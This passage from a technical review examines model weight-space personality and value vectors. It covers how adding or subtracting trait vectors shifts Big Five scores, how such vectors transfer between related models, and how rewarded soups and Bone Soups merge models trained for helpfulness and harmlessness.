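Training on contrasting pairs removes much of what the vectors have in common before they are added. But *Persona Cartography* and the Qwen project both used such pairs, so the pairs can't explain why their results differ. The pairs also leave large side effects. The ten Qwen adapters were trained on them, with instructions to keep everything else about the model at its normal baseline, but each adapter moved its own trait only 1.1 to 5.7 times as far as it moved the other four on average. An easy test would be to add half-differences of Sun and colleagues' vectors, $\tfrac12(\varphi_{\text{high}}-\varphi_{\text{low}})$, in place of single vectors, so that the part common to all ten drops out of the sum.

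Sun and colleagues propose making the vectors orthogonal (at right angles to one another), but they didn't test this. Orthogonality in weight space would remove the shared component that dominates the vectors' sums, but it doesn't guarantee that each vector changes only one trait. In the toy model, the vectors (1.0, 0.5) and (−0.4, 0.8) are orthogonal, yet the first raises agreeableness by 0.5 and the second lowers extraversion by 0.4.

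Recent work on image models seems to support the opposite advice. In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) took 70 copies of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings and merged all 2,415 possible pairs. Many of the merged models did worse than the better of their two parents on ImageNet and on five harder sets of images. The pairs that improved on both ImageNet and the harder sets had well-aligned weight differences.

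Part of this result follows from the merging rule, called Model Stock, which multiplies the average of the two weight differences by

$$\lambda=\frac{2\cos}{1+\cos},$$

where cos is the cosine between them in the layer concerned. At a cosine of 0.9 the rule keeps 95% of the average change, at 0.3 it keeps 46%, and at 0 it returns the original, untuned weights. A poorly aligned pair therefore loses much of its training. A second experiment doesn't have this problem. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues averaged models in the ordinary way, admitting a model only if its cosine with those already chosen was high enough, and the result was about as good as choosing models by their measured accuracy.

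All 70 models had learned the same task, so the direction they shared was the skill, and the rest was largely noise from separate training runs. Personality vectors for different traits overlap in conversational habits, and each trait lies in the part that doesn't overlap. Alignment between vectors helps when the user wants what they share, but hurts when the user doesn't want five copies of it. Model Stock would delete both traits if applied to two trait vectors at right angles.

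The remaining option is to choose a separate coefficient for each trait. Sun and colleagues used one coefficient for all five traits and left separate tuning to future work, while Chen and Pan learned mixtures of adapters for a single trait. If the vectors' effects added, a user could measure how much each vector changes each trait and solve for the coefficients, as in the toy model.

The Qwen adapters show how simply adding up the effects can go wrong. The extraversion amplifier lowers conscientiousness by about 1.6 points, and the conscientiousness amplifier raises it by about 0.5. If the effects added linearly, offsetting the first would take more than three times the trained strength of the second. That is probably too much, because the unmodified model already scored 5.6 out of 7, and the amplifier would have more room to raise the score in a model whose conscientiousness had fallen.

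It is safer to test the mixture and adjust it, and one result suggests that small adjustments usually have small effects. The Qwen team steered the model in 72 directions spread evenly over an earlier map of the adapters, and directions closer together gave more similar personality scores (rank correlation 0.65). But in 24 of those directions, the model got stuck repeating itself on at least one prompt.

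## Does subtracting a trait vector produce the opposite character?

Subtracting a trait vector usually weakens the trait. Whether the model also takes on the opposite trait seems to depend on how researchers made the vector, and the results for personality traits are conflicting.

### Toxicity, the earliest case

In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues subtracted their toxicity vector from GPT-2 Large and compared the result with three alternatives, using an automatic classifier to score 1,000 outputs from each model.

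| Model | Toxic outputs | Average toxicity score | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | 0.45 | over 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |

Subtraction worked better than training on harmless comments, though the difference is only 8 toxic outputs against 18. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict toxic comments badly, produced the fewest toxic outputs but destroyed the model. Its perplexity of 10¹⁰ means that the correct next token typically got a probability of one in ten billion.

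The same researchers used subtraction to make CLIP forget image tasks. In the largest model, average accuracy on the unwanted tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size caused the same loss on ImageNet but left accuracy on the unwanted tasks at 60.9%. The loss on ImageNet therefore probably came from changing the weights in any direction, and the forgetting came from the vector's specific direction.

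Both experiments tested removal, which is easier than reversal. The lowest toxicity score means only that the text contains nothing toxic, so a model that writes nothing but "the" also scores as non-toxic. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes this problem in a related method, which makes a model less toxic by adjusting single vectors inside the network. Most of the vectors with low toxicity scores were "non-toxic as opposed to anti-toxic", because they promoted words such as "the" and "and". Introverts have habits of their own, which a model that merely shows no extraversion may lack.

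### Ten subtractions, ten lower scores

Sun and colleagues subtracted each of their ten personality vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full strength (α = −1) and interviewed the resulting models. If subtraction reverses a trait, subtracting the vector for a low level of that trait should raise the model's score on it.

| Trait | Unmodified | High vector subtracted | Change | Low vector subtracted | Change |
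|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | −1.96 | 3.44 | −0.80 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | −0.89 | 3.22 | −0.43 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | −1.45 | 2.75 | −0.05 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | −1.64 | 3.60 | −0.64 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | −1.27 | 1.75 | −0.82 |

All ten scores fell below the unmodified model's, although the fall for extraversion in the last column is too small to matter. But the paper's text says that subtracting a low-trait vector increased the score. The preprint by Sun and colleagues and the version published at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, both contain the same sentence and table. Swapped row labels can't explain the contradiction, because scores fell in both rows. Unless the table is wrong, the experiment gives no evidence that subtracting a low-trait vector raises a trait.

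The table supports the weaker claim that the vectors contain information about the direction of the trait. For every trait, subtracting the high vector lowered the score by 0.45 to 1.40 points more than subtracting the low vector did. But something else lowers the score whichever vector the researchers subtract.

A disclaimer such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings" contains no sign of worry, so it can get the same neuroticism score as a reply from a calm person. Subtracting the high-neuroticism vector gave a score of 1.30, well below the 2.20 of the model that Sun and colleagues had trained to be low in neuroticism. The edited model may have been exceptionally calm, or it may have often denied having feelings.

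Sun and colleagues don't report how many replies contained disclaimers, but we can calculate how many would explain the last column of the table. If every disclaimer scores 1 and the other replies keep their old average, disclaimers would have to make up 52% of the replies about neuroticism, 25% of those about openness and 3% of those about extraversion. This is possible, since questions about worry are more likely to prompt a remark about feelings than questions about being talkative. Rescoring the interviews without the disclaimers would show whether this explanation is right.

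### Testing the shared-part model

Sun and colleagues blame the fall on the conversational habits that their vectors share. In the notation used earlier, the high vector is $s+t$ and the low vector is $s-t$, where $s$ is the shared part. Suppose that these parts change a trait's score by fixed amounts $S$ and $T$, and that subtracting a part has exactly the opposite effect of adding it. The four possible edits then change the score as follows:

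$$\begin{aligned}
\text{add high: } & S+T, & \text{add low: } & S-T,\\
\text{subtract high: } & -S-T, & \text{subtract low: } & -S+T.
\end{aligned}$$

We can estimate $S$ and $T$ twice, once from the additions and once from the subtractions. For extraversion, adding the high vector raised the score by 1.68 and adding the low vector lowered it by 0.85, so $S=(1.68-0.85)/2\approx0.42$. The subtractions give $S=(1.45+0.05)/2=0.75$.

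| Trait | $S$ from adding | $S$ from subtracting | $T$ from adding | $T$ from subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.71 | 1.38 | 1.47 | 0.58 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.20 | 0.66 | 1.44 | 0.23 |
| Extraversion | 0.42 | 0.75 | 1.27 | 0.70 |
| Agreeableness | −1.23 | 1.14 | 1.68 | 0.50 |
| Neuroticism | 0.72 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.23 |

If the model were right, the additions and subtractions would give matching estimates of $S$ and $T$. The two values of $S$ have the same sign for extraversion and neuroticism but opposite signs for the other three traits. The trait part $T$ always has the right sign, but its value from the subtractions is only 16% to 55% of its value from the additions. A shared part with a linear effect therefore can't be the whole explanation.

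The ceiling of the scale accounts for some of the mismatch, at least for openness, but to explain all of it, the ceiling would have to cut off a large part of the effect. The two estimates of $S$ would match on agreeableness only if the high vector had raised the score to 9.4. It raised the score to 4.69, which is below the top of the scale.

Subtraction failed mainly with the low vectors. Adding any of them lowered the corresponding trait, and so did subtracting it, which no linear effect can produce. Subtraction worked better with the high vectors. For example, adding the high-extraversion vector raised the extraversion score by 1.68 and subtracting it lowered the score by 1.45, which is close to a true reversal on this measure.

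A small change to the model would fit the data better. The unmodified Llama can already answer as a person when instructed to, so adding more of that habit may change little, while removing it makes Llama fall back on disclaimers. Subtraction would then lower the score on every trait, whatever addition did. The values of $S$ from the subtractions fit this explanation, since they are positive for all five traits, including neuroticism. General damage to Llama could produce a similar pattern, and Sun and colleagues can't rule it out because they tested instruction-following only at positive coefficients.

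Subtracting the half-difference $t$ instead of a whole vector would test this explanation, because it leaves $s$ in the model. If losing $s$ caused the disclaimers, they should mostly disappear, and adding $t$ and subtracting it should move the score in opposite directions.

### Adapters that do reverse

*Persona Cartography* reports that multiplying an amplifier by a negative number lowers its trait, and that doing the same to a suppressor raises it. Sun and colleagues failed to find this effect. The most direct comparison uses the frustration that Gemma expresses over impossible puzzles. An inverted neuroticism amplifier had much the same effect as a trained suppressor, and an inverted suppressor had much the same effect as a trained amplifier.

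The inverted suppressor is more convincing evidence than the inverted amplifier. Low frustration after inverting the amplifier could have several causes, since a damaged model, or one that denies having feelings, would probably also score low. Losing the ability to express feelings is a less plausible explanation for the increase in frustration after inverting the suppressor. Sun and colleagues' low vectors failed the same kind of test.

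The difference in training may explain this. Subtracting a vector trained by imitation removes the shared style along with the trait, whereas DPO on contrasting pairs cancels much of that style during training. If the trainer makes a suppressor by swapping the preferred and rejected replies, the suppressor's first training step on each pair is the exact opposite of the amplifier's.

Real adapters are less symmetrical. Each is trained with its own constitution and answer pairs, later training steps depend on earlier ones, and the self-reflection stage doesn't contrast pairs of answers. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* found that even after DPO alone, adapters for opposite traits had an average cosine similarity of −0.08, whereas exact opposites would have −1.

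The cosine tells us how close an inverted vector comes to the trained opposite. If two vectors have length 1 and cosine $c$, the distance between the weights after subtracting one and the weights after adding the other is

$$\lVert-\varphi_{\text{high}}-\varphi_{\text{low}}\rVert=\sqrt{2(1+c)}.$$

The unmodified model is at distance 1 from the model trained for the low trait. If the cosine between the high and low vectors is 0.3, the lower limit for Sun and colleagues' vectors, subtracting the high vector increases that distance to 1.61. At a cosine of −0.08, the distance is 1.36. Subtraction brings the weights closer to those of the low-trait model only if the cosine is below −0.5.

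An inverted adapter can therefore behave like its trained opposite without having similar weights, as long as the remaining difference has little effect on the behaviour being tested. The results suggest that this holds for frustration, but the control adapter also changed Gemma's frustration, so the procedure itself has some effect.

Activation vectors come much closer to being mirror images. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a cosine of −0.843 between the vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary". The usual method averages the activations for replies that show a trait, then subtracts the average for replies that show its opposite. Swapping the two sets of replies reverses such a vector almost by definition, so this cosine is little evidence of how far a trained weight vector can be reversed.

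The Qwen project's scaling results also suggest that contrast helps. Adding and subtracting each of its five factor directions moved the judged trait in opposite ways, though some of the rises were small. However, this project and *Persona Cartography* also differ from the work of Sun and colleagues in data, judges and prompts, so contrast is the most likely explanation but is not established.

### Removed, reversed or damaged?

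After researchers subtract a high-extraversion vector, a model may score lower on extraversion because it has lost its tendency to be outgoing, because it has become actively reserved, or because it can no longer express a personality. The table lists the results to expect in each case on tests that researchers could run.

| Test | Tendency removed | Trait reversed | Expression damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
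| Judge rates how reserved the replies are | little change | clear rise | little change, or scores that mean little |
| Judge rates the other four traits | little change | little change | several change together |
| Prompt asks the model to play an extravert | it can | it can, perhaps less strongly | it can't, or it adds disclaimers |
| Perplexity and instruction-following | about the same | about the same | often worse |

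The first test requires a description of reserved behaviour, so that the judge doesn't treat the absence of extraversion as introversion. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* describes both the low and high ends of all 53 of its traits. A scale with a neutral midpoint also helps, if the judge has clear instructions for scoring a disclaimer.

The second test needs care because most of the Qwen edits lowered conscientiousness and intellect scores whatever trait they targeted, so a fall in those two scores is weak evidence that a model has become careless or incurious. Sun and colleagues' subtraction table gives only the targeted trait's score for each vector, so it doesn't show whether the other four scores also fell.

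Sun and colleagues came close to running the third test by accident, since their interviews asked the model to imagine being a real person. Its disclaimers show that it sometimes failed to do so, which suggests damaged expression in at least some replies. Perplexity might not have revealed this, because a disclaimer can be fluent.

It would also help to test smaller negative strengths. Sun and colleagues tried twenty positive strengths for each vector but only one negative strength, −1. At −0.1 or −0.2, a low-extraversion vector might raise extraversion slightly before the loss of conversational habits cancels the gain. If the score fell even at those strengths, the vector would be a poor way to raise extraversion at any negative strength.

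## Does a vector made on one model work in another?

A personality vector usually works in a second model that shares a parent with the first, though often less strongly. If the models are unrelated, adding the vector directly either is impossible or has unpredictable effects, because weights in the same position can have different functions in the two models. Researchers have developed ways to translate a weight difference from one model to another, but they seem to have tested them only on tasks, not on personality traits or values.

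### Why positions have to match

Addition works entry by entry, so the matrices need the same shape. A token's internal signal is a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B. Sun and colleagues' Llama vectors therefore can't be added to Qwen.

A vector can fail to transfer even when both models' weights have the same shapes. The table shows two tiny networks, each with two inputs and two hidden units (the values a network computes between input and output). They compute the same function but have their hidden units in opposite order. The last column shows the effect of adding 1 to the first output weight.

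| Network | Hidden units | Output | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $h_1=x_1,\ h_2=x_2$ | $2h_1+3h_2=2x_1+3x_2$ | $3x_1+3x_2$ |
| B | $h_1=x_2,\ h_2=x_1$ | $3h_1+2h_2=2x_1+3x_2$ | $2x_1+4x_2$ |

The edit makes A respond more to $x_1$ but B respond more to $x_2$. It would have the intended effect on B if we first swapped the edit's two entries.

Song and Zheng explain that in a network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units each, the units can be reordered within their layers in $(n!)^L$ ways without changing the function the network computes. A single layer of ten units has about 3.6 million orderings. Copies of the same base model share its ordering, which is why task arithmetic in practice needs models that come from the same base.

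### Transfers between children of one model

Sun and colleagues tested their vectors in models that other fine-tuning had adapted from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they had made the vectors from. They didn't simply add a vector to the recipient. If $\varphi_r$ is the recipient's own weight difference from the parent and $\varphi_p$ is the personality vector, the merged model is

$$\theta'=\theta_{\text{parent}}+0.6\,\varphi_r+1.4\,\varphi_p.$$

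The researchers thus reduced the recipient's own weight difference by 40% and added the personality vector at 1.4 times its trained strength. This is a sum of two vectors on a shared parent, much like a sum of two traits, and they again used DARE or TIES to limit interference.

**Characters.** Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama to play characters such as Beethoven, Newton and Voldemort. Adding the high-extraversion vector raised Beethoven's extraversion score from 2.4 to 3.9 out of 5. The original Beethoven admitted to being shy, while the modified one denied it and called himself a genius. Voldemort with the low-conscientiousness vector said that "plans are for the weak". At least in these examples, the model stayed in role while its manner changed.

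Part of the Beethoven model's change could come from weakening its own weight difference, because the parent model is more extraverted, with a score of 2.80. This effect is probably small, since a model 60% of the way from the parent to Beethoven should score about 2.56, which accounts for only 0.16 of the 1.5-point rise. The vector still had less effect on Beethoven than on the parent, which reached 4.48 at a strength of only 1.

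The vectors came from English dialogues, so models tuned for Korean and Chinese are a harder test. The Korean model was also fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Sun and colleagues don't state which model the Chinese one, Llama3.1-8B-Chinese-Chat, was fine-tuned from, or which coefficients they used with it.

| Model | Vector added | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
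|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | High | 4.60 | 3.38 | 4.44 | 4.33 | 3.13 |
| Korean | None | 4.46 | 4.00 | 3.15 | 3.89 | 2.58 |
| Korean | Low | 3.10 | 2.38 | 3.00 | 2.56 | 2.25 |
| Chinese | High | 4.90 | 4.67 | 3.75 | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Chinese | None | 3.32 | 3.20 | 2.25 | 3.11 | 1.43 |
| Chinese | Low | 3.20 | 2.11 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.00 |

Of the 20 changes, 18 are in the intended direction, although four of those are 0.15 points or less. The other two are in the opposite direction: the high-conscientiousness vector lowered conscientiousness in the Korean model, and the low-neuroticism vector raised neuroticism in the Chinese one.

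The merging formula may explain the Chinese exception. The Chinese model scored lower on neuroticism than the parent Llama (1.43 against 2.57). If the researchers scaled its weight difference by 0.6 as well, that step alone would raise the score to about 1.89, most of the way to 2.00. The same calculation doesn't explain the Korean exception, since it predicts a fall only from 4.00 to 3.86. Conscientiousness also fell after most edits to Qwen3.5-4B, whatever their target, so the Korean result may reflect a similar general decline.

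The gap between the high and low rows is a fairer measure of transfer, because both merged models contain the same weakened recipient and the weakening should largely cancel out. Averaged over the five traits, the gap is 1.32 points in the Korean model and 1.98 in the Chinese one, compared with 2.78 in the original Llama at a strength of 1. The Korean model kept a little under half of the effect, even with the vector at a strength of 1.4. Sun and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode underlying traits and not just English wording. In both languages, the model with the high vector scored above the one with the low vector for every trait, which supports this conclusion. But some of the lost effect may well have been tied to English, and interviews in different languages may not be exactly comparable.

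**Images.** The last recipient was Llama-3.1-8B-Vision, which joins a language model to an image encoder through a small connecting network. Sun and colleagues edited only the language model. They chose 200 photographs that Flickr users with strong personality scores had liked, and asked the merged models how each scene made them feel. Ten people compared the replies of the high-trait and low-trait models and picked the reply that was more favourable to the photograph. Sun and colleagues report that models clearly preferred images that matched their assigned personality.

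They take this as evidence that the vectors steer how a model reasons about images, but it may show less than that. An extraverted model may sound pleased with any photograph, so the photographs that introverts liked are the harder test. The models might also have given the same replies to a written description of each scene, in which case the vector changed only how the models talk about feelings.

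**Effect on other abilities.** Sun and colleagues found a "slight" reduction after merging on a Korean translation of AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and a "minor" drop on MMBench, a test of image understanding. Both losses stayed about the same as the personality vector's coefficient changed. If the vector were the cause, we would expect the losses to grow with its coefficient, so a plausible alternative is that merging weakened the effect of the recipient's own training. Testing a model with $0.6\,\varphi_r$ and no personality vector would separate the two causes, but Sun and colleagues don't report that test.

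### Part of the way back to the base model

The *Persona Cartography* team wondered whether their adapters depend on the instruct model's assistant manner, and applied them to blends of the base and instruct weights:

$$\theta_m=\theta_{\text{base}}+m\,(\theta_{\text{instruct}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

At $m=1$ this is the instruct model that the adapters came from, and at $m=0$ it is the base model. *Persona Cartography* finds that the adapters still work at $m=0.25$, with three quarters of the instruction tuning removed. Their measured effect declines at lower values of $m$.

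The researchers aren't sure that the adapters themselves fail there. A model with little instruction tuning may not answer multiple-choice questions properly, which would make its trait score unreliable. Judging free text would help, since even a base model can continue a conversation in a sociable or reserved voice.

The team also left open whether an adapter would apply cleanly to a model fine-tuned to have a very different persona. Sun and colleagues' Beethoven result suggests that it might, although they used another kind of vector and trained the character themselves. Wang and colleagues' style vectors also worked when moved from a base model to its instruct version.

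### New versions of the same model

The idea of transferring a whole way of answering from one model to another is older than personality vectors. In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed the "chat vector", the difference between the weights of a chat model and those of its base model. They added it to a copy of the base model that had been trained further in another language, so that the copy would follow instructions in that language. Here too, the chat model and the copy came from the same base model.

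New releases raise a similar problem, because anyone who fine-tuned the old version must repeat the work unless the changes can be transferred. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, took the difference between the instruct and base versions of Llama 3.0 8B and added it to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They also added the difference from 3.1 to the base version of 3.0. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

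| Model | Competition mathematics (MATH) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 19.3 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base + difference from 3.0 | 29.9 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 50.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base | 17.3 | 66.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base + difference from 3.1 | 44.7 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 28.8 | 64.9 | 76.6 |

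Instruction-following transferred almost completely in both directions. On mathematics and general knowledge, each merged model was closer to the instruct model that supplied the difference than to its own version's instruct model. Moving the whole difference may therefore also transfer the older assistant's character, though the tests didn't measure that.

Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the personality case, in which both models were instruct models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on three languages and added each resulting change in weights to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a multilingual knowledge test, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy. It fell slightly in Sinhala, from 33.0% to 32.3%, where Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct.

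To find out when such transfers fail, Lin and colleagues used five checkpoints, or saved copies, from the training of one model, OLMo 2 7B. Its developers had trained it first on general web text and then, in a shorter second stage, on selected high-quality and specialist data. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same mathematics examples and added the resulting weight changes from each one to the others. The table shows how each change affected the last checkpoint's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

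| Difference added to the last checkpoint | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| From early in the first stage | 19.6% |
| From the middle of the first stage | 17.3% |
| From the end of the first stage | 70.3% |
| From the middle of the second stage | 77.1% |
| Its own (ordinary fine-tuning) | 75.5% |

All these checkpoints come from one training run, yet two of the differences ruined the model's arithmetic. So a common ancestor is not enough if one of the models has since changed a lot. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two models lie in a linearly connected region, meaning that mixtures of their weights also perform well. They add that the receiving model needs a certain level of ability. The best transfer into the checkpoint at the end of the first stage raised accuracy from 24.4% to 39.8%, less than half the gain from ordinary fine-tuning, which reached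 60.4%.

Even a difference that makes a model worse can be a useful starting point for more training. The last checkpoint, with the difference from the middle of the first stage added, reached 78.7% after another round of fine-tuning, compared with 75.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the added difference already contains one round of training on the same examples.

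### Translating a vector before adding it

If two models arrange their units differently, the vector can be rearranged to match the new model. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding the reordering that makes the old model's weights most similar to the new model's, then applying it to the vector. The method needs no training or data. Attention layers, which let a model combine information from different tokens, consist of separate heads, and mixing units from different heads would change what the old model computes. The method therefore pairs whole heads first, then reorders the units within each pair. It pairs the heads using their singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs and don't depend on the order of its rows or columns.

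Real models may differ by more than the order of their units. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) starts from how training produces a weight difference. For one training example, let $a$ be the signal entering a layer and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. With plain gradient descent at step size $\eta$, the total change to the layer's matrix is

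$$\varphi=-\eta\sum_i g_i a_i^{\top}.$$

Suppose that the new model's signals are a rotated version of the old ones, so that $a_i'=Ra_i$ and $g_i'=Qg_i$. The same training would then have changed the new model by

$$\varphi'=-\eta\sum_i Qg_i\,(Ra_i)^{\top}=Q\varphi R^{\top}.$$

Reordering is the special case in which $Q$ and $R$ only shuffle entries. The method estimates both matrices from a small set of examples, without updating any parameters. The derivation is only approximate for real training, because the steps are more complicated and the signals change during training. According to the paper, earlier methods that match activations or gradients perform much worse than fine-tuning the new model directly.

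No exact rotation exists between models of different widths. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) instead tries to reproduce the update's effect on the layer's activations, and reports better results than existing vision and language baselines.

A different approach leaves the vector where it is and deletes the entries that would do harm. This is the idea in Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*. Take a vector (0.2, −0.1, 0.3), and suppose the loss in the new model has gradient (−1, −2, 0.5). To first order, adding the vector changes the loss by

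$$(0.2)(-1)+(-0.1)(-2)+(0.3)(0.5)=0.15,$$

so the model gets worse. Only the first entry lowers the loss, and keeping that entry alone changes the loss by −0.2. The method needs a few gradients from the new model but no training. Its authors report that it beats both plain addition and fine-tuning on a handful of examples.

None of these porting studies seems to have tested a personality trait or a value. Lin and colleagues measured mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following, and the translation methods are also designed to carry over task skills. A personality vector would be easy to add to such an experiment. It would be useful to compare the ported high and low vectors and have a judge score all five traits, because a poor translation might weaken the intended trait but leave the side effects.

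### Repeating the recipe is a different result

*Persona Cartography* trained new adapters for each of six models from three families. Sun and colleagues likewise made a separate set of vectors for Qwen. These experiments show that a training procedure works on several models, but not that a vector made on one model would work on another.

Even the recipe doesn't always work unchanged on another model. It failed on the model trained only on text from before 1930 until *Persona Cartography* rewrote the prompts and constitutions in the language of the period. After that, only some adapters clearly shifted their trait.

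Still, for models of this size, training a new vector on the new model is usually safer than porting an old one. Training a vector as Sun and colleagues did is quick, and their dialogues already exist as a dataset. Porting makes more sense when the training data is no longer available or the new model is too expensive to fine-tune.

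## Can vectors for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness be combined?

Adding vectors for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to one model can raise its scores for all three at once. But the values sometimes conflict. For example, an answer that leaves out dangerous details is less helpful to the person who asked for them. Most research on combining value vectors is therefore about finding good compromises and letting users choose among them after training.

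### One model per reward

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, started with a model that already follows instructions and used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy for each reward. They then took a weighted average of the copies:

$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1.$$

Because the coefficients add up to 1, this average equals $\theta_{\text{start}}+\sum_i\lambda_i\varphi_i$, where $\varphi_i$ is the weight difference for reward $i$. A rewarded soup is therefore a sum of value vectors in which increasing one value's share leaves a smaller share for the others.

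Researchers judge such a collection of models by its Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model in the collection does better on one reward without doing worse on another. Suppose four models score (8, 2), (6, 6), (5, 5) and (2, 8) for helpfulness and harmlessness. The (5, 5) model is off the frontier because the (6, 6) model scores higher on both. The choice among the other three depends on how much the user cares about helpfulness and harmlessness. The frontier also depends on which reward models do the scoring.

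The alternative to a soup is to train on a weighted sum of the rewards, which takes a new training run for every weighting. Rame and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries written by LLaMA-7B, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They measured the area between each method's frontier and an ideal point, so smaller is better. The soups scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, while training on weighted sums scored 0.340 and 1.186. The soups therefore gave about the same range of compromises with only two training runs.

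The experiment with a chat assistant is weaker evidence about conflicting values. It averaged four copies of the assistant, each trained on a different reward model, but all four reward models scored whether an answer was adequate.

### When averaging gives the best model

The supplement to *Rewarded soups* derives a case in which averaging is exactly right. Suppose that reward $i$ is highest at $\theta_i$ and falls off with the squared distance from it:

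$$R_i(\theta)=R_i(\theta_i)-\eta_i\lVert\theta-\theta_i\rVert^2.$$

The constant $\eta_i$ sets how steeply the reward falls. A user who gives reward $i$ the weight $\mu_i$ wants the highest value of $\sum_i\mu_iR_i$. At that point the gradient is zero:

$$-2\sum_i\mu_i\eta_i(\theta-\theta_i)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{\sum_i\mu_i\eta_i\theta_i}{\sum_i\mu_i\eta_i}.$$

For every set of preferences, the best model is a soup, a weighted average of the trained models. However, its coefficients are proportional to $\mu_i\eta_i$, so they can differ a lot from the preferences $\mu_i$.

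Take a model with a single parameter. Helpfulness is best at 0 with $\eta=1$, and harmlessness is best at 1 with $\eta=4$. For a user who values them equally, the formula gives

$$\frac{0.5\cdot1\cdot0+0.5\cdot4\cdot1}{0.5\cdot1+0.5\cdot4}=0.8.$$

The user's combined reward falls short of the total of the two separate maxima by 0.40 at a coefficient of 0.8, by 0.625 at the midpoint, and by 0.50 with the harmless model alone. An even mixture is therefore worse here than the harmless model alone, even though the user cares equally about both values. Users can avoid this mistake without knowing $\eta$ or doing any further training, by trying several coefficients on test prompts and keeping the best.

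Trying different coefficients is not enough when the steepness depends on the direction. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters:

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2.$$

The specialists (the models trained on one reward each) are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). For equal preferences, applying the formula to each parameter separately gives $x=2$ and $y=-0.6$. But a soup can only reach points on the line between the specialists, where $x=2$ requires a coefficient of 0.5 on the specialist for $r_2$ and $y=-0.6$ requires 0.8. The best single coefficient is 0.71, which leaves the combined reward 0.26 below its maximum, compared with 0.90 below for a coefficient of 0.5.

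The supplement also limits how bad this can get. Let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness in any direction, and suppose that each specialist scores $\Delta$ below the other on the other's reward. With equal preferences, the best soup then falls short of the best possible model by at most

$$\frac{(M-1)^2}{4(M-1)^2+16M}\,\Delta.$$

This is 3% of $\Delta$ for $M=2$ and 17% for $M=10$, and never exceeds 25%. The result assumes quadratic rewards, which is plausible only while training moves the weights a short distance.

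### Bone Soups

Xie and colleagues change the models that go into the soup. Their method has three steps:

1. **Train on mixtures.** With two rewards, one model trains on $\beta r_1+(1-\beta)r_2$ and the other on the same mixture with the shares swapped. The share $\beta$ is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, chosen in trial runs a fifth as long as the full training.
2. **Convert preferences into coefficients.** The shares form a matrix $B$, with one column per model. For preferences $\mu$, the merging coefficients are $\lambda=B^{-1}\mu$.
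3. **Extrapolate.** The merged model moves 10% to 50% further away from the starting model, by an amount that the researchers choose on validation data.

For $\beta=0.6$,

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad B^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-2\\-2&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

A user who wants 60% of $r_1$ and 40% of $r_2$ gets one of the trained models unchanged. A user who cares only about $r_1$ gets three times one model's weights minus twice the other's, which is far outside the range between the two models.

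The table applies the first two steps to the two-parameter example and shows how far each method's combined reward falls below the maximum.

| Weights on $r_1$ and $r_2$ | Rewarded soup, coefficients equal to preferences | Rewarded soup, best coefficients | Bone Soups, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.001 |
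| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |

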